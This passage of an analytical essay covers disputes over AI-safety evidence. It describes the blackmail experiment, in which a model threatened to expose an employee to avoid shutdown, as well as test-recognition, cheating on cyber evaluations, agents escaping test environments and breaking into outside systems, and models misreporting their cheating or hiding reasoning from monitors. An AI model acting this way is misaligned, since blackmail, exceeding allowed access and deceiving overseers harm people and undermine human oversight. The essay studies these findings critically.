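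Fort kept arguing about discovery. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that AISLE had found six confirmed flaws in curl after the Mythos scan had found one. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he compared public tallies for the operating system FreeBSD and got three flaws each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same release cycle. He has a product to sell, but other people can check these counts. The counts compare AISLE's whole system with whatever Anthropic chose to publish, and don't show what either side spent.

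The review also didn't settle whether anyone should hold such a model back. Two people could accept the seven-month figure and still disagree about whether a head start for large companies justified keeping the tool from everyone else. Anthropic gradually widened access, and in October 2026 it introduced three tiers through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models.

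### A blackmail scenario and its audience

The facts of the experiment in the older dispute were never seriously in doubt. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how, in spring 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional employee's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 wrote to him threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and models from other companies sometimes did the same.

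The researchers had worked towards this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team kept removing harmless options until the harmful one looked best. When a model found that it could email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch wanted to educate people about the risk with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". He also stressed that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and that they could always have accepted the shutdown.

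This is a reasonable way to find out whether there is a line a model won't cross, because a model with an easy alternative never has to approach it. But the researchers searched for a situation in which models would often cross it, so the 96% partly reflects how well they searched and is a poor estimate of how often models cross the line in general.

Press coverage mostly left this out. One headline read "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and the result came up in Congress. An article in the legal publication Lawfare said there was little doubt that the transcripts showed something like a guilty mind. It did not attribute real intentions to the models, but it argued that their behaviour was best explained by a goal and a threat to that goal. In one run, a model wrote that it faced an explicit threat to its existence and that its best move was to use the employee's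 secret, then drafted the email. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, concluded instead that researchers can easily steer a model into behaviour that makes headlines.

### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, twelve AISI researchers published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of this whole line of research. The paper compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and excited researchers collected many such stories. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without knowing it, and the field soon lost its funding.

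Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on scheming, by which they mean a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers don't want. They thought the field relied too much on anecdotes. In a well-known one, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to try to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep machines out. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

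They also found that many studies lacked an adequate control condition, which would show how a model behaves when the supposed cause is absent. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, but the result is equally consistent with the explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

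Another criticism was that nobody had clearly defined what counts as scheming. Experimenters often give a model one goal and then let it discover a reason to pursue another. If it wavers between completing its task and obeying an order to shut down, they may report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless scenario, where nobody would call wavering an existential threat. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavers there too, the experiment shows how models handle conflicting instructions.

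The last complaint was that researchers wrote that models "pretend" and "understand that they are scheming", although a model can play almost any character that a prompt asks for. A convincing performance doesn't reveal a wish to hurt anyone, just as it doesn't when an actor plays a gangster. Summerfield and colleagues said that the blackmail study left the model no other way to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the study showed little about how often models would resort to blackmail in less contrived conditions.

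The critique is strongest against claims about frequency and motive. It is weaker against the finding that a widely used, safety-trained model would write a blackmail threat without being told to. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that models can produce such behaviour, and said they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. Sacks nevertheless cited their paper as proof that the methodology was flawed and designed to grab headlines.

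### What the researchers conceded

Transformer collected responses from researchers who worked on scheming. Evan Hubinger, who helped run the blackmail study, said that the team had always stated prominently that it was a stress test and not normal use, and that others were responsible for misreading it. Ryan Greenblatt felt that critics were grouping his work with weaker studies, though the AISI paper had praised one of his experiments for its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, thought the criticisms applied to fewer papers than a quick reader might suppose. He agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but wanted to keep doing fast, rough exploration because models change so quickly.

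Part of the argument was about the purpose of the tests. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne distinguishes existence proofs from estimates of propensity. An existence proof shows that a model can do something harmful, which is enough to justify studying that harm. Deciding how much money and effort the harm deserves requires an estimate of the model's propensity to cause it in conditions like those of real use. The blackmail study was a good existence proof but was never suited to estimating propensity. Mayne thinks frightening demonstrations probably bring in more funding than they misdirect, but he warns that exaggeration will eventually make the field lose credibility and makes it hard to tell whether the problem is getting better.

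Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* shows how difficult the second job is even for specialists. Apollo, a non-profit that designs such tests, conceded that its test suite mixes capability and propensity. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be better at scheming or just more inclined to do it, and the scores don't show which. Apollo had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Opus 4, and later wrote that it still didn't know whether this advice had been adequate or overly cautious.

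The two sides had moved closer on method. Nobody in the exchange defended the 96% figure as an estimate of behaviour in ordinary use, and people on both sides wanted more controls. They still disagreed about whether the behaviour revealed anything lasting about the models or only reflected the story the researchers had written.

### A perfect score

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had never resorted to blackmail in the test. It attributed the original behaviour to tendencies that the model had picked up earlier in training. The safety training for the Claude 4 models had failed to suppress them because it consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations in which the model uses tools and acts by itself. The experiment had therefore exposed a gap in the training, whatever it showed about scheming.

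It is less clear what a score of zero on the blackmail test proves. Anthropic found that training a model on situations very similar to the test lowered the blackmail rate, but the model did no better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero this way, yet it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike those in its training. Training on quite different material worked better. In one experiment, teaching the model to give careful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas improved its test score as much as training it on a far larger set of near-copies of the test. Even so, Anthropic said its audits could not rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

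When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, the company declined to publish full results from the blackmail scenarios. The model so often wrote that it suspected a test that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

### Models that recognise tests

Models that recognize a test can undermine its validity, and Apollo Research encountered this problem early. In one scenario, a model could copy itself to another server, and some models noticed that the file supposedly containing them was far too small. Others noticed implausible dates. The evaluators fixed these flaws but expected capable models to keep finding new ones. At that stage, models wrote that they were being tested and acted on that belief in fewer than 1% of cases.

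Summerfield and colleagues doubted the usual description of models' ability to recognize evaluations. In the best-known study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether they came from an evaluation. A model can sort transcripts correctly without any information about its own situation, just as a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without any information about where its own computer is. By 2026, though, models such as Mythos 5.2 were commenting on tests while taking them.

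In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues, including a researcher from AISI, published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). They report that in simulated workplaces, models from several developers sometimes secretly changed work they objected to, or helped users conceal fraud. Several of their methods are close to the AISI critique's recommendations. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, reported the behaviour's frequency with a margin of error, and published every transcript. They also warn that they searched for failures and tailored scenarios to the models they were working with, so a low rate for another model might only mean that they hadn't found the scenarios in which it fails. Even a model that misbehaves in none of the 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 16%.

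In one scenario, a single model wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test, while models from most other developers did so in two or fewer. That model also misbehaved secretly most often, but it did so about equally often whether or not it had mentioned a test. Lynch and colleagues could not tell whether recognising a test had affected its behaviour. For their main examples, they chose transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but they accepted that a model might recognise one without writing it down.

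A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. It may behave better than usual, so a clean result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It may also take the scenario for fiction and play the villain, so an alarming result is weak evidence too. Readers tend to assume whichever effect suits them, so concerned readers discount the clean results and sceptical readers discount the alarming ones, each with a respectable reason.

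### Models that cheat

Capability tests also have a validity problem. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked, Mythos Preview among them, sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the task's rules or goes beyond its scope to take a shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that weren't the target, including the ones they were running on. AISI had set up one test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model taking it wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and tried to reach the institute's testing systems from there, which set off a security alert.

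Models do not reliably report their own cheating. When AISI asked them about it, their answers did not consistently disclose it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts for every capability result it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results, but it can't guarantee this because reviewers can only remove the cheating they notice. METR had already found that cheating significantly affected its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

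This weakens the evidence on Mythos Preview somewhat, but people can at least check a suspicious success. In one of the new exploitation benchmarks, for example, an attack counts only if it uses the specified flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured the target 226 times in 898 tasks, but only 157 of those successes met this rule.

The cheating is also evidence about propensity, and it avoids several of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. Nobody prompted the models to cheat or wrote a story to elicit cheating. AISI measured how often the models cheated, and used the word "cheating" without claiming that they meant to deceive anyone. A sceptic can still object that these were hacking exercises, where looking for ways around obstacles is the whole task, so the models may have misunderstood where the limits were. AISI thought genuine misunderstanding might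 explain some of the models' answers.

### Why the first dispute split more easily

A claim that a model can carry out an attack can be tested clearly by running the attack. One success shows that the model can do it, unless it cheated, and other people can inspect how it succeeded. Many statements that had seemed to conflict turned out to all be true once someone asked which version, test and half of the job each one concerned. For example, Stenberg could be right about curl while Anthropic was right about exploitation. Resolving these conflicts did not require either side to change its view of AI companies.

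A propensity has no meaning apart from the situations in which a model might act on it. The rate of blackmail in real use depends on how often each kind of situation arises and on how often the model resorts to blackmail when it does:

rate in use = sum over situations of (share of situations × rate of blackmail in that situation)

The experiment measured a 96% blackmail rate in one very unusual situation. If one working session in a million resembled that situation, it would add about one case of blackmail per million sessions to the overall rate. If one in a thousand did, it would add 960. People who expect companies to give AI agents wide powers over sensitive information will assume the larger share, and people who regard the scenario as fiction will assume a share close to zero. More runs of the same test can't settle this disagreement, because they don't measure how often such situations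 occur.

The two sides also disagree about terms. Security experts had argued about how well Mythos Preview could exploit a flaw, but they agreed on what exploiting a flaw meant. Researchers who study scheming still disagree about whether the word requires an intention, and whether a system that can play any role has intentions of its own. Someone who thinks scheming requires an intention and that such a system has none can accept every transcript as accurate and still deny that any of them shows scheming.

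The contrast between capability and propensity is only part of the explanation, because part of the first dispute also went unresolved. People could count the flaws that Mythos Preview's users had found, but nobody had published how much searching it took to find them, so no one could tell from the counts whether the model was better or its users had searched more. The blackmail rate has the same defect, since it too counts events without counting the opportunities for them.

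AISI's account of its July incident is unusual in giving both, though for a cyber exercise rather than ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues describe a case that happened outside any test. An AI agent submitted code to an open-source project, and when a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. That is fairly close to the behaviour in the blackmail experiment. It proves that an agent can act this way without a researcher closing off its other options, but nobody knows how many agents had their code rejected and did nothing.

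## What reaches the public record

No one writes a news story about an AI agent that has its code rejected and does nothing in response. Before people can argue over an event, someone has to notice it, decide that it matters and publish it. Many events are never published, and the published ones are far from a random sample. Companies' own test results go through a similar filter.

### How an event becomes an entry

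Editors of the AI Incident Database work from news articles, court filings and other public documents, many of which readers submit. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to exclude harms that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They also include near harms, but only when something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Readers can therefore learn from the database about safeguards that failed, but very little about those that worked.

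The OECD's monitor uses language models to label about 1,000 AI-related events a day, supplied by a news service, as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article about an event, and the event is given the most common label, so an incident can be recorded as a hazard because of how journalists describe it. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, because the models would probably mistake later articles for reports of new events. A correction published a month later may therefore never reach the entry.

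The two lists grow at different speeds. The OECD monitor grew from about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 in early December, or roughly 30 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 between May and July, fewer than two a day. Both cover the same world, so most of the difference must come from how people collect and count entries. Merging the lists doesn't help much. A German register opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, including these two, but Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* warned that several records can describe the same event.

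The public record includes very few events from inside AI companies. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of entries in the AI Incident Database concern systems not yet deployed. Yet some of the most discussed events of 2026 happened during testing, and the public knows about them mainly because the testers disclosed them.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate

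Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes up how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how much of the harm anyone reports:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose a database records 100 incidents in a year when people use AI agents for 1 million hours, and 200 the next year, when they use them for 3 million hours. Recorded incidents have doubled while use has tripled, so the recorded rate has fallen by a third, from 100 per million hours to 67. Whether the true rate fell depends on reporting. If the database caught half of all incidents in the first year, the true rate that year was 200 per million hours. The second year could have gone in several ways:

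| Share recorded in year two | True incidents | True rate per million hours | Change in true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 83 | −58% |
| 50% | 400 | 133 | −33% |
| 25% | 800 | 267 | +33% |

Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when use grows and harm per use falls, and "escalating" when both grow. The same 200 entries would count as mitigating in the top two rows and escalating in the bottom one. In the middle row, harm per hour of use has fallen, but the number of people harmed has still doubled. A hospital treating the victims cares about that total, although someone deciding whether to use an agent cares about the rate.

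The share of AI incidents that gets reported could rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues that public attention inflates the count, but that journalists lose interest as AI becomes routine. It tentatively suggests that under-reporting has the larger effect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from surges of attention. That may correct for a burst of publicity, but not for harms that nobody noticed.

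The choice of what to count can matter more than any of this. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated the number of conversations behind those entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from three entries that each summarised many cases. One of the three drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users, and a single company disclosure like this can add more conversations to the estimate than all the news stories in the database.

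The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, shows how these problems combine. It recorded 306 cases of AI systems deceiving users or defying instructions in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to the Chinese portal Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented this as a sharp rise. But June and July account for only 464 of the 1,664 cases the observatory had counted by late August, so the other months must have averaged at least 200, and the rise looked sharper because June's count was unusually low.

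The Croatian site Dalmacija Danas, in *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, adds that the cases come from posts on X, mostly by programmers, and that most caused no serious harm. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Programmers who read that news may have posted about odd behaviour they would have ignored in June. Their agents may also have misbehaved more often, and the count can't separate increased reporting from increased misbehaviour.

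### Small harms and rare catastrophes

Even a perfect record of minor incidents would reveal little about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose Ana expects one catastrophe for every 10,000 incidents of the kind the observatory records, and Ben expects one for every 10 million. Ana would put the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,664 incidents at 85%, and Ben would put it at more than 99.9%. None has happened, which favours Ben's view by a factor of less than 1.2.

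This calculation also assumes that small and large harms have the same cause. Fraud with a cloned voice has a different cause from losing control of an AI system, so a thousand more cases of fraud wouldn't help Ana or Ben. A single case can be more useful when it reveals a new kind of failure. For example, the observatory recorded agents that imitated their users' writing to authorize actions that needed human approval. Anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard should learn more from the first such case than from the fiftieth.

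Each camp finds support in the same record. The observatory's researchers want governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services, and to require companies to report serious cases. People who care most about present harms can point to MIT's tracker, where the most common purpose of the systems is making deepfake videos. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical newsletter essay, reviews five incidents that made the news in autumn 2026 and argues that each was less serious than it first appeared. In one, an Anthropic model sent a made-up murder tip to a Philadelphia website, where a spam filter caught it. The essay also criticises the media for covering AI failures like plane crashes and never mentioning how often the systems work normally.

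That complaint about the missing denominator is fair, but the number of known cases may also be too low. The model sent the murder tip in July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. If a developer can take two months to notice what its own model did, other cases may never have been noticed.

### What companies must report

Laws could fill some of these gaps, but the current ones mostly send information to officials:

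| Law | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | No required publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | No required publication |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary |

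The European Commission hopes that Article 73 will build public trust in AI, among other aims. Companies will have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it may have caused a death, and two for some widespread violations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Yet Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has to combine the reports that reach different authorities, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

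Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that in July the EU postponed the duties for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 73 will presumably cover little before then. Forkast reported that by June only nine of the 27 member states had fully appointed the authorities they needed.

SB 53 is already in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way out of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until action may come too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach, in which developers manage their own risks and disclose their evidence, government bodies check it, and later laws can build on what they learn.

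However, the law sets a high bar for which incidents developers must report. These include certain security breaches, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, but another company might not disclose a similar incident. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to amend the law so that developers must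 monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

The public won't see individual reports either. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and CalMatters (2025) noted that readers won't learn which models caused the incidents because the summary will be anonymized.

### How aviation separates the jobs

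Mengesha and colleagues name aviation among the industries where incident monitoring has improved safety. The American system is strong partly because it separates hearing about mistakes from punishing them. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and has no power to penalise anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration does have that power, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings but can't fine the airline. Airlines also know how many flights they operate, so investigators can turn accident counts into rates.

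AI has nothing comparable. In the EU, a report goes to the authorities that supervise the company and can investigate it. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, may receive companies' incident reports and pass them to other officials. A company lawyer would reasonably treat such a report as an admission of fault and keep it as short as the law allows.

Aviation's reporting system wouldn't be simple to copy. Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but only a few companies build frontier models, so outsiders could often guess which one a report concerned. Protection from punishment is also easier to defend for a pilot who misread an instrument than for a company that saved money on security. A closer equivalent would be confidential reporting by individual engineers and outside evaluators. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI points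 out that the law gives outside evaluators no protection from retaliation.

### What developers choose to publish

Developers choose most of the tests in their system cards and decide which results to include. Suppose a dangerous model would pass each of a developer's safety tests half the time and a safe one would pass 90% of the time, with each test independent. If the developer runs five tests and the model passes all five, that result is about 19 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, since (0.9/0.5)⁵ ≈ 19. Now suppose the developer ran 20 tests and published only five that the model passed. The system card would look the same, but even a dangerous model has a 99% chance of passing at least five of 20 tests, so the published results provide almost no evidence of safety.

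This can happen without dishonesty. A team that gets a surprising result checks whether the test was broken, and sometimes finds that it was. If the team checks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, the published set will look better than the full one. Selection can also make models look worse, as it did when researchers searched for a scenario in which models would resort to blackmail. In both cases, readers need to know how many tests or scenarios the team tried.

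Developers also withhold results for legitimate reasons. In the dispute over Mythos Preview, describing an unpatched flaw would have helped attackers, so outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's claim on trust. Commercial reasons are harder to check. CalMatters reported that companies can redact what they call trade secrets from the documents SB 53 makes them publish. A reader can't tell whether a redacted paragraph protects a training method or hides an embarrassing score.

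Outside testers provide some check. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let AISI test their models without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, and METR published criticism of Anthropic's risk report after reviewing it. But a tester who needs a developer's cooperation to test its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* replied that such programmes suit large companies, which can afford them, and do nothing about the engineering failures behind the Hugging Face break-in. Whether the evaluators help will depend largely on whether they can choose their own tests and publish results the company dislikes.

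### Does disclosure earn trust?

The strongest evidence about the newest models stays inside the companies. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their most powerful unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed. In tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* adds that, according to Axios's sources, the models had sometimes been impossible to control in tests.

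These sources have seen models that almost nobody outside the companies has tested, so their fears are worth taking seriously. But worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than calm ones do, so two dozen sources can't show how common the worry is in companies with thousands of employees. Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders can't judge the danger independently while the models' characteristics remain secret.

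Replying to Axios, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security.

Six days earlier, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had released a statement that said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 prominent signatories. They accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while itself warning that such AI could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center also criticized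 Anthropic for dropping, in February, its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell short, and alleged that the company had tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National.

Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) observed that the statement attacks the company's conduct and contains no technical test of its models. Some of the evidence against Anthropic came from its own publications, including the revised policy and a securities filing that described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the signatories, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors about the advantage it gave them. More test results would not have answered the critics, because they doubted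 what the company would do with the results. The company's reply to Axios doesn't resolve this either, because it is a statement about how the company may behave in future, and the critics object that Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment of that kind.

The signatories don't agree about AI risk. They include Tegmark, who warns of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival developer xAI, also signed. People with opposite views about the danger of AI can apparently distrust the same company, so a fall in trust in one company is poor evidence that the public has become more worried about AI.

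### AISI's report on its own mistake

AISI published embarrassing details of its own July 2026 incident, in which agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. It detected the activity on 28 July, stopped the runs within an hour and published its account on 4 August. AISI disclosed that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had worded some tasks so badly that the agents wrongly believed no permitted solution existed. It also admitted that it had failed to revisit its decision about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

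AISI gave the number of runs for the models involved, so readers can calculate rates. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the other 44 runs. These rates may exaggerate the difference between the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so a single bad run may have helped cause others. Readers know this only because AISI published a detailed account.

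Critics asked why AISI had allowed internet access at all, especially after the Hugging Face break-in. Others said it was unsurprising that a model told to hack something would do so. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called AISI "a good group" and approved of its plans for tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. He rejected the theory that evaluators and companies were staging such incidents, but thought the companies, and OpenAI above all, badly needed better security.

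AISI had also released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents, so people on both sides had something specific to check. Schneier concluded from the prompts that the agents went well beyond the assignment but broke no explicit prohibition, a more precise verdict than either "rogue AI" or "publicity stunt". One expert's approval doesn't show that the public trusts AISI more. AISI also wrote the account of its own failure, which is why METR's planned review matters.

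### How much to publish

Publishing everything could cause harm. Full transcripts of a successful cyberattack could help people repeat it, and SB 53 requires officials to consider cybersecurity and national security before they share an incident report. But readers can usually assess a result without the dangerous details. They need to know how many attempts the model made, which safeguards were off, and what counted as success. A tester can also delay publication. Before publishing, AISI worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left behind.

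Published tests also lose their value if developers train on them or on close copies, as Anthropic found with its blackmail scenario. An independent body could keep some tests secret, publish only their scores, and release the tests once it stops using them. Sceptics would then have to trust that body, so it would help if people from several camps had a say in choosing the tests.

The most difficult objection is that openness may make people less candid. AISI's frankness brought it ridicule as well as praise. In the weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents, federal regulators began investigating both companies, and California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *Profitable Panic*. Other developers may decide it is safer to describe such incidents vaguely or not to look for them.

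But secrecy also harms others. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had accessed private files on a Medicare statistics site, and a government can't protect its systems from an intrusion it doesn't know about. If every developer had to report incidents, the honest ones would at least no longer stand out. AI Central suspects that large companies favour such requirements because smaller rivals can't afford the paperwork, but requiring only a short incident report would answer much of that objection.

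Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state's first summary will show how much of that information reaches the public. If even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, the summary may list very few incidents, and some readers will take a low number as official reassurance. They could judge the number better if the state also published how many reports didn't qualify and what kinds of events those reports described.

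## How environmental assessments have handled contested evidence

Since the 1960s, governments have asked scientists to help settle disputes about air pollution, nuclear waste and the climate, often through scientific assessments, in which experts review existing evidence to inform decisions. Some assessments helped rival governments agree on treaties, while others produced good research that hardly affected policy. Daniel Sarewitz thinks research rarely ends a dispute that is really about values. A group of researchers centred at Harvard compared how people run assessments and who takes part, and reached a more hopeful view.

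### Why more research can deepen a dispute

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) begins with a dispute that scientists did not settle, the 2000 US presidential election. The result depended on Florida, where George W. Bush's certified lead was 537 votes out of almost six million. More than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or too many. Sarewitz imagines giving the problem to experts, with statisticians modeling the errors of each voting machine and psychologists studying confusing ballots. They would still need a rule for what counts as a vote, and an unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the new president without agreeing on the tally.

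Environmental disputes are harder, in his view, because science gives every side sound facts to use. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". Someone who wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions can cite models in which warming brings more extreme weather. An opponent can cite research that attributes growing storm losses mainly to where people build. Both findings may be right. Nobody can consider every fact about a problem this large, so people have to select some, and their values influence which ones seem important.

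Scientists' training can have the same effect. Oceanographers proposed measuring global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, and biologists objected that the noise might harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objection. Sarewitz sees a similar split over a 2001 paper reporting that genes from modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A crop engineer called the paper worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studies how genes spread agreed that the methods were flawed but thought half of the paper was well supported. Removing conflicts of interest wouldn't eliminate these differences. A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities and one who studies how slowly hospitals adopt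 software will also tend to notice different risks.

Sarewitz also thinks uncertainty often reflects competing bodies of knowledge that do not fit together, so more data may not resolve it. His best example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. In the early 1980s, hydrologists estimated that 4 to 10 millimetres of water a year flowed through the rock. Later work lowered this to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, dry enough to meet the safety standard, and the estimate stood for over a decade. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for the site, had sponsored the research. Under outside pressure, it then dug a tunnel and found water containing traces of nuclear weapons tests, so the water had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. After twenty years of research, seven outside experts put the flow at between 1 and 30 millimetres a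 year, a wider range than the first estimate.

### Settling the values first

Sarewitz argues that politicians should debate their goals openly before they ask scientists how to achieve them. For deadlocked disputes, he suggests a "quiet period" in the scientific debate. Anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum would also have to declare their values and private interests. Politicians could then no longer justify inaction by saying they were waiting for more research.

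Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, object that a quiet period for research would bring back the separation of facts from values that Sarewitz had shown to be unworkable. They would rather have scientists discuss openly how their own assumptions affect their results. In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) answer that people don't resolve political conflicts by agreeing on a philosophy of knowledge. They argue that conflicts end when one side becomes strong enough to impose its view, or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to continued conflict. Their account of politics is persuasive, but it weakens the case for a quiet period, because research is one of the main ways to find such options.

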